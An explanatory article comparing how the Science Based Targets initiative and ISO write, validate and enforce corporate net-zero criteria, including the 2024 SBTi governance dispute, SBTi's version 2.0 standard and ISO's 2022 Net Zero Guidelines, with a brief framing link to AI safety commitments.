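# Moving net-zero criteria from private initiatives into ISO standards, and what it suggests for AI safety commitments

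## Net-zero claims and the bodies that set criteria for them

A net-zero commitment is a public promise by a company or other organization to cut its greenhouse gas emissions as far as it can by a set date, and from then on to remove from the atmosphere as much as it still emits. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets climate goals for countries but does not define net-zero commitments for companies, so private organizations wrote their own criteria for judging commitments, plans and claims. The best known of these organizations is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity registered in England and Wales. More than 11,000 companies have set targets with it, according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026).

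Since 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also been writing criteria for net-zero claims. ISO is a formal standards body whose members, one national standards body per country, approve standards by consensus and vote. SBTi is a private non-governmental organization that writes and approves criteria under its own rules. AI developers now make public commitments about the safety of their models, and it is still undecided who should write the criteria for them. Companies and governments have been working on the same question for climate commitments for about a decade.

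### Net zero and carbon neutrality

A hypothetical furniture maker causes 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year, measured in CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a century. The firm's own boilers and vans emit 10,000 tonnes, which are its direct or Scope 1 emissions. Power stations emit another 15,000 tonnes to make the electricity it buys, which is Scope 2. The other 75,000 tonnes are Scope 3, which covers everything else in the value chain, from felling timber and making foam to shipping sofas and burning them at the end of their lives. A target that left out Scope 3 would cover only a quarter of this firm's emissions. Scope 3 is the largest part of reported emissions for many organizations, according to ISO's guide to the public consultation on its draft net-zero standard.

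Suppose that after five years the firm has cut its emissions to 90,000 tonnes and buys 90,000 carbon credits. A carbon credit is a tradeable unit for one tonne of CO2-equivalent that a project has reduced or removed, usually somewhere else. The buyer retires the credit in a registry so that nobody can claim it twice. The firm could seek to call itself carbon neutral, meaning it has reduced its footprint and offset the rest.

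Organizational net zero is much further off. ISO's *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), the draft of the future standard ISO 14060, defines it as a condition in which the organization has cut all the emissions in its inventory to a residual level and carbon dioxide removals counterbalance the rest. If a firm emits 100,000 tonnes and its residual level is 10,000, it has to cut 90,000 tonnes and remove 10,000, for example by paying for machines that draw carbon dioxide from the air and store it underground.

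The two claims also differ in what happens to the atmosphere. In the carbon-neutral year the firm emits 90,000 tonnes. If its credits come from reductions, other emitters release 90,000 tonnes less than they otherwise would have, but the firm's own gas still accumulates. In the net-zero year 10,000 tonnes go up and 10,000 come down. For this reason ISO bars companies from counting credits as progress toward their reduction targets, though they may use removal credits against the residual. (This vocabulary is a convention for organizations. In the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, carbon neutrality means net-zero CO2, so at the scale of the planet the terms overlap.)

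ISO's draft defines residual emissions as those left at the net-zero date after all technically and economically feasible reductions. To determine them, a company starts from a published emissions pathway, such as one for its sector, and reassesses feasibility as the date approaches. SBTi uses a number for at least one common type of Scope 3 target, which limits residual emissions to approximately 10% or less. Under either approach, whoever decides which reductions are feasible also decides how much a company can use removals in place of cuts.

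### Four separate jobs

When a company announces that its target "meets the standard", as many as four bodies may be involved. One wrote the criteria, and another checked the company against them. A third may have accredited the checker, or formally recognized it as competent. A fourth may have made the criteria binding by law or contract. The SBTi and ISO systems divide these roles differently.

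| Job | SBTi system | ISO system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | SBTi | ISO's committees and national members |
| Checking a company | SBTi Services, a subsidiary of SBTi | The company itself, a customer or an independent firm |
| Accrediting the checker | SBTi gives its own recognition to validation bodies | National accreditation bodies |
| Making the criteria binding | Customers and lenders can, by contract | Governments can, by law; customers and lenders can, by contract |

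Checkers validate a statement about the future, such as a target, by judging whether the assumptions and methods behind it are reasonable. They verify a statement about past data or results by establishing whether it is materially correct and meets the criteria. A checker can validate a company's 2035 target today, but must wait for the 2035 figures to verify that the company met it.

The charity that sets SBTi's criteria wholly owns SBTi Services Limited, the company to which businesses submit their targets for validation. SBTi's *Validation services* page describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. SBTi's *Conflict of interest statement* lists separate policies for the charity's Technical Council and for the subsidiary's Validation Council and Target Validation Team. The two organizations are therefore formally separate, but the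 separation rests on the group's own rules. The one outside check is the third-party assurance that larger companies need for the emissions data from which their targets start.

ISO writes criteria but does not check whether companies meet them. Under the draft net-zero standard, a company may choose a first-party check (by itself), a second-party check (by someone with an interest in it, such as a customer) or a third-party check (by an independent body). ISO explains that its neutrality principle does not allow an International Standard to mandate one of these, although policymakers who cite the standard may do so. A company could therefore claim conformity based on either an internal review or an outside audit, and readers need to find out which it used.

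A national accreditation body can vouch for an independent checker. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses checkers against ISO/IEC 17029. UKAS's *Validation & Verification Body Accreditation* page describes that standard as general requirements for impartial, competent and consistent work. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the British branch of Bureau Veritas, a large inspection company, covers both regulated and voluntary programmes. For ISO 14068-1, the carbon neutrality standard, ISO wrote the criteria, the certification firm NQA checks companies against them, and UKAS accredited NQA to do so, as NQA (2025) announced in December.

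The last job falls to whoever has power over the company. UKAS (2026) accredits verifiers to ISO standards for the UK Emissions Trading Scheme and for CORSIA, the offsetting scheme for international aviation, so binding climate rules already rely on ISO standards. Those standards cover the competence of the people who check emissions data, not companies' net-zero targets. SBTi's criteria can also spread from one company to another. Under its 2026 standard, a company may meet its Scope 3 obligation by getting a growing share of its direct suppliers or customers to set science-based targets, which gives it a reason to include such targets in its purchasing terms.

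### How ISO makes a standard

ISO had 177 members in May 2026. Each forms a national committee from industry, government, academia and civil society, which decides the country's position and nominates experts. Technical committees and their subcommittees do the international work. Subcommittee 7 of technical committee 207, which has a Canadian secretariat, is responsible for the net-zero standard. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure, which ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. A country joins a committee either as a participating member (P-member), which must vote, or as an observer (O-member), which may comment and attend meetings. Outside organizations can obtain liaison status, which lets them contribute to the drafting but not vote.

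A text normally passes through these stages:

1. Proposal. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts to it.
2. Working draft. A working group writes the text. Experts whom countries appoint sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers.
3. Committee draft. National members comment, for eight weeks by default, and revision continues until the committee's chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus.
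4. Draft International Standard (DIS). All national members, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
5. Final draft. Members vote again over six weeks and can no longer change the technical content. The committee skips this stage if the DIS has passed and needs no technical changes.
6. Publication.

ISO cancels a project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

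Consensus in this system means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important group of stakeholders. The committee's leaders must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may go ahead, and the objector may then appeal.

The ballots on the DIS and the final draft have stricter rules. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Because the second condition covers all votes, countries that took no part in the drafting can make a draft pass or fail. If 60 P-members vote 42 to 18 and nobody else votes, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favor but fails the second, because 30% of all votes are against.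 If 30 countries outside the committee also vote, 27 to 3, the share against falls to 21 in 90, or 23%, and the draft passes.

ISO published its first net-zero guidelines in 2022 as an International Workshop Agreement (IWA). Any organization may register for an IWA workshop without an appointment from its national standards body. The workshop's chair decides when the participants have reached consensus, and ISO publishes the result without a vote of its members, unless someone appeals. The procedure is quick and open, but it does not establish that countries approved the text. ISO/IEC also allow competing IWAs on the same subject. Each IWA lasts at most six years before it must become another kind of document or lapse, so the 2022 guidelines reach their limit in 2028.

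In ISO documents of any type, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company needs to meet only the requirements to claim conformity. Under the draft net-zero standard, a company *shall* update its transition plan at least every five years and *should* assess the emissions that its existing assets lock in. SBTi uses "shall" in much the same way, to set conditions for companies that submit targets for validation, and keeps "must" for outside constraints such as the law. In both systems, requirements bind only those who choose to use the document, unless a government or a contract makes it compulsory.

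### The weight of international standards in trade law

Governments that want to make such criteria compulsory have a legal reason to consider ISO standards first. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and aims to stop them from using product rules as hidden trade protection. ISO/IEC point out that the agreement gives international standards a special status, and that a WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which standards qualify: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a "development dimension" (the needs of developing countries).

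Under Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it where one exists, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and serves a recognized aim, such as protecting the environment, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that challenges it has to rebut that presumption. The treaty describes an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO fits that description, but SBTi doesn't because it is a charity with trustees and no national members. A ministry that wrote SBTi's criteria into law would therefore have to defend them on their merits.

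The treaty does not oblige any government to regulate net-zero claims, and it does not turn a voluntary standard into law. A government may also depart from an international standard if it can show that the standard would not achieve the government's aim. Article 2.4 applies to "technical regulations", which the treaty defines as rules on the characteristics of products or the related methods of producing them. ISO wrote its net-zero draft for organizations and excluded products, services and brands from its scope. A law on what a company may say about its own emissions could therefore fall outside Article 2.4, so an ISO net-zero standard probably has a smaller trade-law advantage than an ISO standard for a product such as batteries.

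ISO's practical advantage is that its national members have the right to adopt its texts and republish them as national standards, a form that regulators already know how to cite. On the cover of the net-zero draft, ISO tells reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations may one day refer to the text.

### Legitimacy, rigor and uptake

Legitimacy, meaning who decides and by what process, is the first of three tests for comparing criteria from private initiatives and ISO. *Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five standard-setters, including ISO and SBTi, on governance and accountability, independence, strategy and purpose, and process and technical rigour. It assessed the organizations rather than the technical quality of their standards, on the ground that opaque decisions or badly managed conflicts of interest can undermine trust in climate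 commitments. What it calls technical rigour mostly concerns how a body develops and revises its standards, so it belongs under legitimacy.

Rigor depends on which provisions are requirements, how much they leave to the company's judgment, and whether an independent party must check compliance. Uptake concerns who uses the criteria, whether companies that adopt them, customers that insist on them or governments that cite them. Criteria can pass one of the three tests and fail another. National members can vote by a large majority for weak requirements, strict criteria cut no emissions if companies don't adopt them, and lenient criteria may attract users because they are lenient.

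## The Science Based Targets initiative: criteria and validation by a private body

Five organizations founded SBTi in 2015: CDP, which runs a system through which companies disclose environmental data; the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' program for responsible business; the We Mean Business Coalition, which works with companies on climate policy; the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organization; and WWF, a conservation group. SBTi was a joint project with no legal form of its own until 2023. It became a company that June and a charity in November, and its founders had largely finished handing over staff and assets by December 2024, according to SBTi's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

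The founders still have a say in how the charity is run. All of them except the UN Global Compact are its legal members, and each member may appoint one trustee if the existing board agrees. The UN Global Compact sends a non-voting adviser. When SBTi approved the 2024 accounts, its board had three trustees from the founders and four independent ones.

At first SBTi validated only near-term targets. In October 2021 it issued version 1.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which also required companies to promise to reach net zero by 2050. Under the procedure the board adopted in December 2023, SBTi's staff research and draft a standard and consult the public on it. The Technical Council, a group of outside experts appointed by the board, then reviews and approves the text, and the board adopts it.

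SBTi Services, the subsidiary that validates targets, began trading in July 2024, and its earnings help fund the charity's work. The Open Charities entry for the *Science Based Targets Initiative* lists income of £22.2 million and spending of £9.9 million for the accounting period that ended in December 2024. ImpactAlpha's *Science Based Targets Initiative meets realpolitik on the path to Net Zero* describes a potential conflict of interest, because SBTi sets the standards and also makes money by checking companies against them. Stricter criteria could reduce the number of paying applicants.

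### Who has validated targets

SBTi had validated the targets of 2,079 companies by the end of 2022 (Jessop, 2024, *Climate target group in turmoil over carbon offsetting plan*, Reuters). SBTi counted 4,200 at the end of 2023 and more than 6,900 a year later. The total had passed 11,000 by June 2026, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

By the end of 2024, SBTi had validated about 1,400 of these companies, roughly a fifth, against the net-zero standard. The rest had only near-term targets, which SBTi validated under separate criteria. Another 2,775 companies had committed to set targets but had none yet.

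The count gives a small firm the same weight as Apple or Volkswagen, both of which have validated targets, so it is a poor guide to the share of global emissions the targets cover. In mid-2024 it did not include Amazon and Intel, which had chosen not to follow SBTi's framework, or Microsoft and Walmart, which had failed to get targets validated, according to Trellis' *Science Based Targets initiative CEO resigns, citing personal reasons* (2024). SBTi also turns away companies that extract oil, gas or coal, because it has not finished its methods for them.

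Companies have commercial reasons to take part. The law firm Slaughter and May writes in *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* (2026) that companies, investors and civil society generally treat the standard as a benchmark for a credible commitment. In a survey that SBTi cites, 95% of companies reported a benefit to their reputation and 80% reported better relations with investors. The survey also found that 86% reported a positive effect on the pace of their emissions cuts, but the companies were judging a decision they had already made, and the survey did not compare them with similar companies without targets.

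### The dispute of April 2024

For many companies Scope 3 is the hardest part of a target, because suppliers and customers produce the emissions. On 9 April 2024 SBTi's board published a statement on environmental attribute certificates, which could make that part easier. Each certificate records an environmental benefit, such as a megawatt-hour of wind power or a tonne of low-carbon steel, and a company can buy it separately from the power or the steel. The board counted carbon credits as certificates too. SBTi (2024) announced it had "decided to extend their use" for Scope 3 beyond the existing limits, and promised draft rules by July. The hypothetical furniture maker could then have hoped to meet part of its Scope 3 target by buying credits from a forest project, with no change at its suppliers.

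Staff objected within a day. Jessop reported that they wrote to the board and the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, calling for the board to withdraw the policy and for Amaral and the trustees who had supported the change to resign. A second staff letter, which Trellis printed in full in *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024), focused on procedure. Staff wrote that the board could not make such a decision alone under the December 2023 rules, and that it had not informed or consulted the Technical Council. Staff had given the board a summary of the evidence about certificates from companies and others, but had not finished analyzing that evidence.

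The outside advisers were angry too. Stephan Singer of the Climate Action Network resigned from SBTi's technical advisory group, and 31 members of the advisory groups signed a protest letter, according to edie's *Experts threaten to quit SBTi's advisory groups*. María Mendiluce, who ran the We Mean Business Coalition and sat on SBTi's board, defended the change. She told Jessop that companies needed more clarity and flexibility on Scope 3 and that the change would bring more investment into cutting value-chain emissions.

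SBTi's account changed over the next ten days. On 12 April it added a clarification that its standards had not changed and that any revision would follow the normal procedure, including approval by the Technical Council. On 19 April SBTi (2024) called the original statement a "strategic steer" to explore the role of certificates. It maintained that the board had acted within its remit, and regretted that the statement was open to misinterpretation. The original text partly supports this account, since the board promised consultation and draft rules in it. But the board also announced that it had "decided" to extend the use of certificates, which goes further than asking staff to explore the idea, so the staff's reading was the more natural one.

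The Technical Council took a similar view in a confidential letter of 20 June. The Star's *Top verifier of CO2 claims suffers new blow* (2024), a Bloomberg report, quotes the council's warning that markets had understood the statement as an immediate change to the standards, which would have breached SBTi's procedures. The council asked for an external review of how this had happened, and for the board to publish its minutes and set up procedures for monitoring outside influence. It did not ask for anyone to be replaced. On 2 July Amaral announced that he would leave at the end of the month for "personal reasons", according to AFP's *CEO of world's corporate climate arbiter to quit amid turmoil* (2024). Mendiluce and the board's chair, Francesco Starace, stayed.

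At the end of July SBTi published the research it had promised. *SBTi decision on use of carbon offsets to tackle Scope 3 emissions* (2024), by the law firm Linklaters, notes that one paper reviewed the evidence on carbon credits and cited studies that had found various types ineffective, although SBTi called the overall findings mixed. Another paper proposed that companies should not count credits from outside their value chains toward emissions targets, according to *SBTi's plans for its net zero standard revision* (2024) by NewClimate Institute, a German research organization that assesses corporate climate plans.

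Some of the governance reforms that SBTi now lists predate the dispute. It set up the Technical Council in 2023 and incorporated the validation subsidiary that October. After the dispute, it added three trustees in May 2025 and, in January 2026, joined ISEAL, a membership body that promotes good practice among sustainability standards (SBTi 2026). Since July 2026, new members have joined the council each year, so that the whole council no longer changes at once, and a nominations committee with two outside members has proposed the candidates. SBTi publishes minutes of the council's meetings back to January 2024 on its *Technical governance* page, though the council's letter had asked for the board's minutes. The board still appoints the council, and McGivern and colleagues found that all five standard-setters they reviewed largely lacked formal ways to evaluate their boards' performance.

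### Version 2.0: from registration to a published target

SBTi published version 2.0 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026, after two public consultations. It had also surveyed 323 companies and run pilot tests with 50, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies can submit targets under it from 1 February 2027, and until 31 January 2028 they may still choose the previous version, 1.3.1. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, compared the two versions for NewClimate Institute. The main differences are these:

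| | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target allowed | Separate targets |
| Length of near-term targets | 5 to 10 years | 5 years |
| Near-term Scope 3 target | Required if Scope 3 is over 40% of emissions | Required for larger companies |
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required |
| Residual emissions | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No fixed maximum |

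The change to net-zero targets is smaller than it looks, because companies could already get near-term targets validated without promising net zero. Version 2.0 also replaces the separate criteria that allowed this.

Suppose the furniture maker with 100,000 tonnes of emissions applies under version 2.0. It first registers, and SBTi confirms that it is eligible and puts it in one of two categories. SBTi (2026) places a company in Category A, wherever it is based, if it has a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees. The thresholds are lower in high-income countries, where Scope 1 and 2 emissions of 10,000 tonnes are also enough. The furniture maker emits 25,000 tonnes in those two scopes, so it is in Category A if its parent company is Swedish. If the parent is Vietnamese, with 900 employees and a turnover of €300 million, the firm is in Category B and does not have to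 set a Scope 3 target.

Once registered, the firm may publicly commit to setting a target. Under the existing system, it then has 24 months to set one.

The Swedish firm next draws up an inventory of its emissions for the latest year with complete data, and that year becomes the base year. An independent party must give the figures at least limited assurance, the lighter of the two usual levels of audit. The firm then sets a five-year target for each scope.

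For Scope 1, a company can cut emissions in a straight line, follow a pathway for its sector, or plan around the life of its equipment. The last option would suit a firm whose boilers all wear out in 2033, because it could make the cut when it replaces them instead of showing the same cut every year. For Scope 2, a company can reduce emissions or raise its share of low-carbon electricity, which may include nuclear power. That electricity generally has to come from the same grid region and from plants no more than 15 years old.

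Scope 3 offers the most choice:

- The firm can set one target for total emissions. If the base year is 2027 and the residual level is 10%, it has to go from 75,000 tonnes to 7,500 by 2050. On a straight line that is about 2,900 tonnes a year, which leaves some 60,000 after five years. (The 10% comes from the standard's non-binding summary. The criterion itself refers only to a level consistent with an eligible pathway.)
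- It can promise that a growing share of its direct suppliers or customers will set science-based targets and, over time, make progress against them.
- It can set separate targets for particular categories or activities, such as the share of its steel that is low-carbon or the share of its sofas that it designs for reuse.

The firm's near-term target does not have to cover all of Scope 3. Greenhouse gas accounting divides these emissions into 15 categories, such as purchased goods and business travel, and the target has to include only those that each make up at least 5% of the total, which is 3,750 tonnes for this firm. If seven categories came to 3,000 tonnes each, the firm could leave out all seven, or 28% of its Scope 3 emissions. It can also exclude employees' commuting and certain emissions over which it has no practical influence, whatever their size, if it reports the amounts and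 the reasons. The new criterion sets no minimum for overall coverage. The previous version required coverage of 67% of Scope 3, according to Trellis' *SBTi's net-zero overhaul prioritizes flexibility and short-term accountability*.

The company's board approves the targets, along with a transition plan that lists the actions, timing and assumptions behind them. The company then submits the package to SBTi Services and pays for validation. If the targets meet the criteria, SBTi displays them on its public dashboard within six months. In most cases a Category A company has up to 15 months to publish its transition plan.

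A validated target shows that a company's plans met the criteria when they were checked, not that its emissions have fallen. Neither SBTi nor the validation body verifies the company's data. The validator confirms that the transition plan contains the required elements but does not judge whether the plan is feasible. The company has not necessarily promised net zero unless the dashboard lists a net-zero target.

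### Missed targets and best efforts

Under version 2.0, SBTi will also review companies' progress after validation, which Hans and Mooldijk say it has not done before. Each company reports its progress every year and prepares a fuller assessment at the end of the five years. A Category A company needs independent assurance of the figures behind that assessment. A validation body then checks the assessment against SBTi's criteria, and the company sets its next targets.

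Companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. They must use every means within their control and report what obstacles they met, but a company that does so can miss its target and remain in the system. SBTi's chief executive, David Kennedy, told Trellis that a "binary approach" does not work in a world of uncertainty and dependency. Missing a target requires faster cuts afterwards. If the furniture maker had cut its Scope 3 emissions only to 70,000 tonnes by 2032, it would then have to cut about 3,500 tonnes a year to reach 7,500 by 2050, up from 2,900.

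A company that repeatedly falls behind would face steeper and steeper targets on paper, so the system needs a point at which SBTi refuses to renew its validation. SBTi intends to set minimum progress criteria for renewal in a separate assurance manual. Until the manual is published, nobody can tell how much a company must achieve to show that it made its best effort.

Version 2.0 allows certificates again, with limits, and this time the change went through the full procedure. A company must first take all feasible direct action in its own operations and value chain. After that, it may act within a system it shares with others, such as a power grid or a group of suppliers in one region. If technology or infrastructure rules that out too, it may act elsewhere in the same sector, but high cost alone is not a sufficient reason. Certificates can support these indirect steps and count toward progress,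 but they must match the activity that causes the emissions. The furniture maker could buy a certificate for low-carbon steel to address the steel in its bed frames, but not a credit from a forest project. It would also have to report the purchase separately, and could claim only that it contributed to cleaner steelmaking, because its own emissions inventory would be unchanged.

The board therefore got part of what it had announced in 2024. Ordinary carbon credits remain excluded, and SBTi told Just Drinks that companies could not use offsets to meet their targets.

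### Recognition for ongoing emissions

Credits have a separate role in a voluntary program called Ongoing Emissions Responsibility, which recognizes companies that pay for climate action elsewhere while they are still emitting. SBTi does not count these payments toward the companies' targets.

At the lowest of the program's three levels, "Engaged", a company covers 1% of its emissions over five years. If the furniture maker emitted 100,000 tonnes in each of those years, it could qualify with 5,000 tonnes of credits. "Advanced" requires a company to cover all of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and at least 10% of its total. The furniture maker would have to cover 125,000 tonnes, either with credits or with a budget of $2.5 million ($20 a tonne). For "Leadership", it would have to cover all 500,000 tonnes with a budget of $40 million ($80 a tonne) and use the money to support 500,000 tonnes of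 verified reductions or removals.

SBTi plans to make part of this compulsory for Category A companies from 2035. They would have to support carbon removals equal to 1% of their emissions in that year, rising to 100% by their net-zero year. SBTi calls the requirement illustrative and will review it in version 3.

### Flexibility and comparability

Hans and Mooldijk call version 2.0 a mature framework that covers the key elements of credible target setting. They list several new requirements, including the transition plan and a commitment by relevant companies to phase out revenue from products and services that rely on unabated fossil fuels. They also welcome the separation of claims based on a company's own emissions from claims based on certificates.

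Hans and Mooldijk mainly criticize the number of options for Scope 3 targets. Suppose the furniture maker promises to cut its Scope 3 emissions by a fifth in five years, and a competitor promises to raise the share of its suppliers with science-based targets from 20% to 40%. Both can obtain the same validation, but a customer cannot work out which promise will prevent more emissions. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that such supplier targets, or similar ones for customers, are effective. They also point to a clause that lets some companies leave emissions from the use of their products out of near-term targets. Those emissions can make up most of the footprint of a carmaker or an appliance maker, although a company that uses this exception still needs a long-term target and a plan for them.

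They also regret that SBTi dropped an hourly matching rule that was in its earlier drafts. Hourly matching means buying low-carbon electricity generated in the same hour the company uses it. Large users now only have to report how much they match, and can earn recognition if they match at least half. Kennedy told Trellis that hourly matching was probably good but that there was little evidence for it, and SBTi has asked for more evidence.

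SBTi generally defends flexibility on the grounds that companies differ in what they can control. In his foreword to the standard, Starace writes that companies had set targets in good faith and then met obstacles such as technologies that were not available at scale and poor information about suppliers. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains the choice of methods in the same way. Kennedy justified making long-term targets optional by saying that businesses do not usually commit themselves 20 years ahead.

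These are good reasons for a standard that many companies can use, and a steelmaker and a software firm probably do need different kinds of targets. But they are a weaker answer to the criticism, which is about companies in the same industry. Hans and Mooldijk fear that SBTi will become a campaign to mobilize companies and will no longer single out the leaders. The problem predates version 2.0. Under the previous version, SBTi validated the 2030 and 2050 targets of the fast-fashion company Shein, which put it in the same class as H&M. Hans and Mooldijk see substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' climate strategies, but offering fewer options would not by itself have made SBTi's validation reflect those differences.

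The overlap between versions makes comparison harder still. Companies can choose which version to use until the end of January 2028, and SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* (2026) says those that stay with version 1 can also use the best-efforts approach. Hans and Mooldijk think the best remedy is SBTi's sector standards, which could require every company in an industry to use the same measures. For carmakers, they suggest mandatory targets for the zero-emission share of vehicle sales, broken down by region and vehicle type. SBTi is already working on new standards for the car and power industries.

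## The 2022 ISO Net Zero Guidelines

SBTi was one of many bodies publishing net-zero criteria in 2022. *Defining Net Zero for organisations* (McGivern, Axelsson et al., 2022) reported that by mid-2022 a third of the companies on the Forbes 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had a net-zero target, up from a fifth a year earlier. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, complained of "a deficit of credibility and a surplus of confusion" about such targets. In November 2022 ISO published International Workshop Agreement 42 (IWA 42), the Net Zero Guidelines, as a common reference for companies and for the bodies that write rules for them.

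### How far the initiatives disagreed

McGivern and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, compared 33 standards and voluntary initiatives. They read the documents of each one in July and August 2022 and coded them against the same list of questions, such as whether companies had to set interim targets. They found several differences:

- Of the 25 initiatives that encouraged companies to measure Scope 3 emissions, 12 wanted companies to count all of them, eight accepted a part and five did not specify.
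- Sixteen recommended net zero by 2050 at the latest, and 17 gave no date. B Corp, a certification scheme for companies with social and environmental aims, was alone in asking for 2030.
- Eleven let companies choose between an absolute target and an intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of output. If a furniture maker halved its emissions per sofa and made three times as many sofas, it could meet an intensity target while its total emissions rose by half.
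- Fifteen restricted offsets to residual emissions, but only a few, SBTi among them, put a number on what counted as residual.

However, the initiatives rarely contradicted each other outright. Some dealt mainly with measurement and others with targets or reporting, so many of the gaps reflect a narrow focus rather than disagreement. The criteria were still scattered and often incomplete, so a company with most of its emissions in Scope 3 could follow respectable guidance that left much of Scope 3 out.

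McGivern and colleagues describe these initiatives as part of a "conveyor belt", an idea they take from Hale (2021). New practices tend to start in voluntary initiatives, then large campaigns consolidate them, and then formal standards or regulation spread them or make them binding. The ISO guidelines were an attempt to move net-zero criteria from the campaigns to the formal standards system.

### Three months of open workshops

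The project behind the guidelines, Our 2050 World, began at the COP26 climate conference in 2021. Its founders were ISO, the UN's Global Innovation Hub, the national standards bodies of Britain, Canada, Kenya, and Trinidad and Tobago, and Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that recruits companies, cities and others to make net-zero pledges. The British Standards Institution (BSI) listed these founders in a post on the Scottish Government's *Work to internationally agreed Net-Zero Guiding Principles* page. BSI convened the project and hosted the workshop. Its Colombian counterpart, ICONTEC, chaired the group that developed the text, according to Specification Online's *BSI convening international process designed to bring clarity and credibility* (2024).

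Participants met online. In Oxford Net Zero's *ONZ contributes to new global guidelines for clarity on net zero action* (2022), Kaya Axelsson, one of the technical authors, recalled working through 4,000 comments and debating every line. She had also co-written the comparison of the 33 initiatives, which gave the drafters an overview of existing criteria to draw on. The workshop approved the text in September 2022, and ISO launched it on 11 November at COP27 in Egypt. That same month, a UN expert group published *Integrity Matters*, its own recommendations on net-zero pledges.

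The guidelines took three months to develop, according to Faint's (2022) slides for BSI, *ISO Net Zero Guidelines*. An ordinary ISO committee may take three years to reach a final draft.

The figure of 1,200 experts from more than 100 countries, often mentioned in descriptions of the process, is a count of registrations. Faint describes the 1,200 as organizations that registered to participate, and BSI's *Net Zero Guidelines* page describes them as organizations and individuals that did so. Neither source gives a figure for how many attended a workshop or sent comments. However, IEMA, a professional body that took part, credits that many experts with putting the guidelines together in its article *IWA 42 restating the obvious or a crackdown on greenwash*, and BSI has written that they "contributed". Participants in an IWA agree as individuals, so the figure also doesn't mean that 100 countries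 approved the text.

### What a company should do

ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022) define net zero much as ISO's later draft standard does, but they define residual emissions more strictly, as those that remain after "all possible actions", meaning all that are technically and scientifically feasible. The definition does not include cost.

According to a note in the text, residual emissions generally cannot exceed 5–10% of the baseline, or 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes for the hypothetical furniture maker with 100,000 tonnes of emissions. ISO also lists example reductions for 2050, in line with SBTi's 2021 standard: 100% for power, 95% for cement, 93% for iron and steel, and 72% for forestry, land and agriculture. The last figure leaves residual emissions of 28%, well above the 5–10% range.

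The furniture maker should reach net zero by 2050 at the latest and set interim targets every two to five years. These should be consistent with halving global emissions between 2018 and 2030, and ISO suggests at least halving emissions every decade if possible. On that schedule, if the company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2018, it would emit 50,000 in 2030, 25,000 in 2040 and 12,500 in 2050. That is still more than 10% of its 2018 emissions, so it would have to cut faster at some point.

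A company should include all relevant Scope 3 emissions in both its interim and long-term targets, and justify any it leaves out. The furniture maker would normally start with its full 75,000 tonnes.

ISO is also strict about electricity. A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the local grid or from the energy contracts it has signed. The second method lets a firm with enough renewable energy contracts report emissions close to zero while it draws the same electricity as its neighbors. ISO recommends the grid average whenever possible. It also advises companies not to rely on certificates that assign the renewable part of a mixed supply to particular buyers.

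Emissions cuts come before removals, and companies should use offsets only when they have no alternative. Only removals can balance residual emissions, so a credit for protecting a forest that somebody might otherwise have felled does not qualify. No offset should count toward an interim target. An independent party should verify the removals, and the storage should last about as long as the gas would have stayed in the atmosphere. If the furniture maker balanced its last 10,000 tonnes with a new forest and the forest burned down, the firm would not be net zero again until it had made up the loss.

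A company that buys removals for emissions above the residual level may be able to claim carbon neutrality, but not net zero.

### Fair shares and advice to rule-makers

McGivern and colleagues found few existing initiatives with concrete provisions on equity, and only seven of the 33 gave guidance on historical emissions. ISO recommends that large organizations and those in developed countries aim for net zero earlier than others, potentially well before 2050. Under the guidelines, a company determining its fair share should consider its resources, its own past emissions and those of its industry, and the past emissions and economic conditions of the places where it operates.

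A Swedish furniture maker should therefore move faster than a similar firm in Vietnam, but ISO provides no formula for how much faster. Two Swedish firms could weigh the same factors and set net-zero targets of 2038 and 2049. Each should publicly explain its reasoning, which would at least let critics compare the two.

The guidelines also contain advice for "governance organizations", which ISO defines broadly enough to cover governments, regulators and voluntary initiatives such as SBTi. The guidelines recommend that those that regulate start with the largest organizations and the highest-emitting sectors. They should require annual third-party verification of emissions reports, absolute reduction targets, and full information about plans and timelines, while allowing for small firms' limited capacity. This was more demanding than usual practice, since only 12 of the 33 initiatives in the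 Oxford comparison recommended third-party verification of reports.

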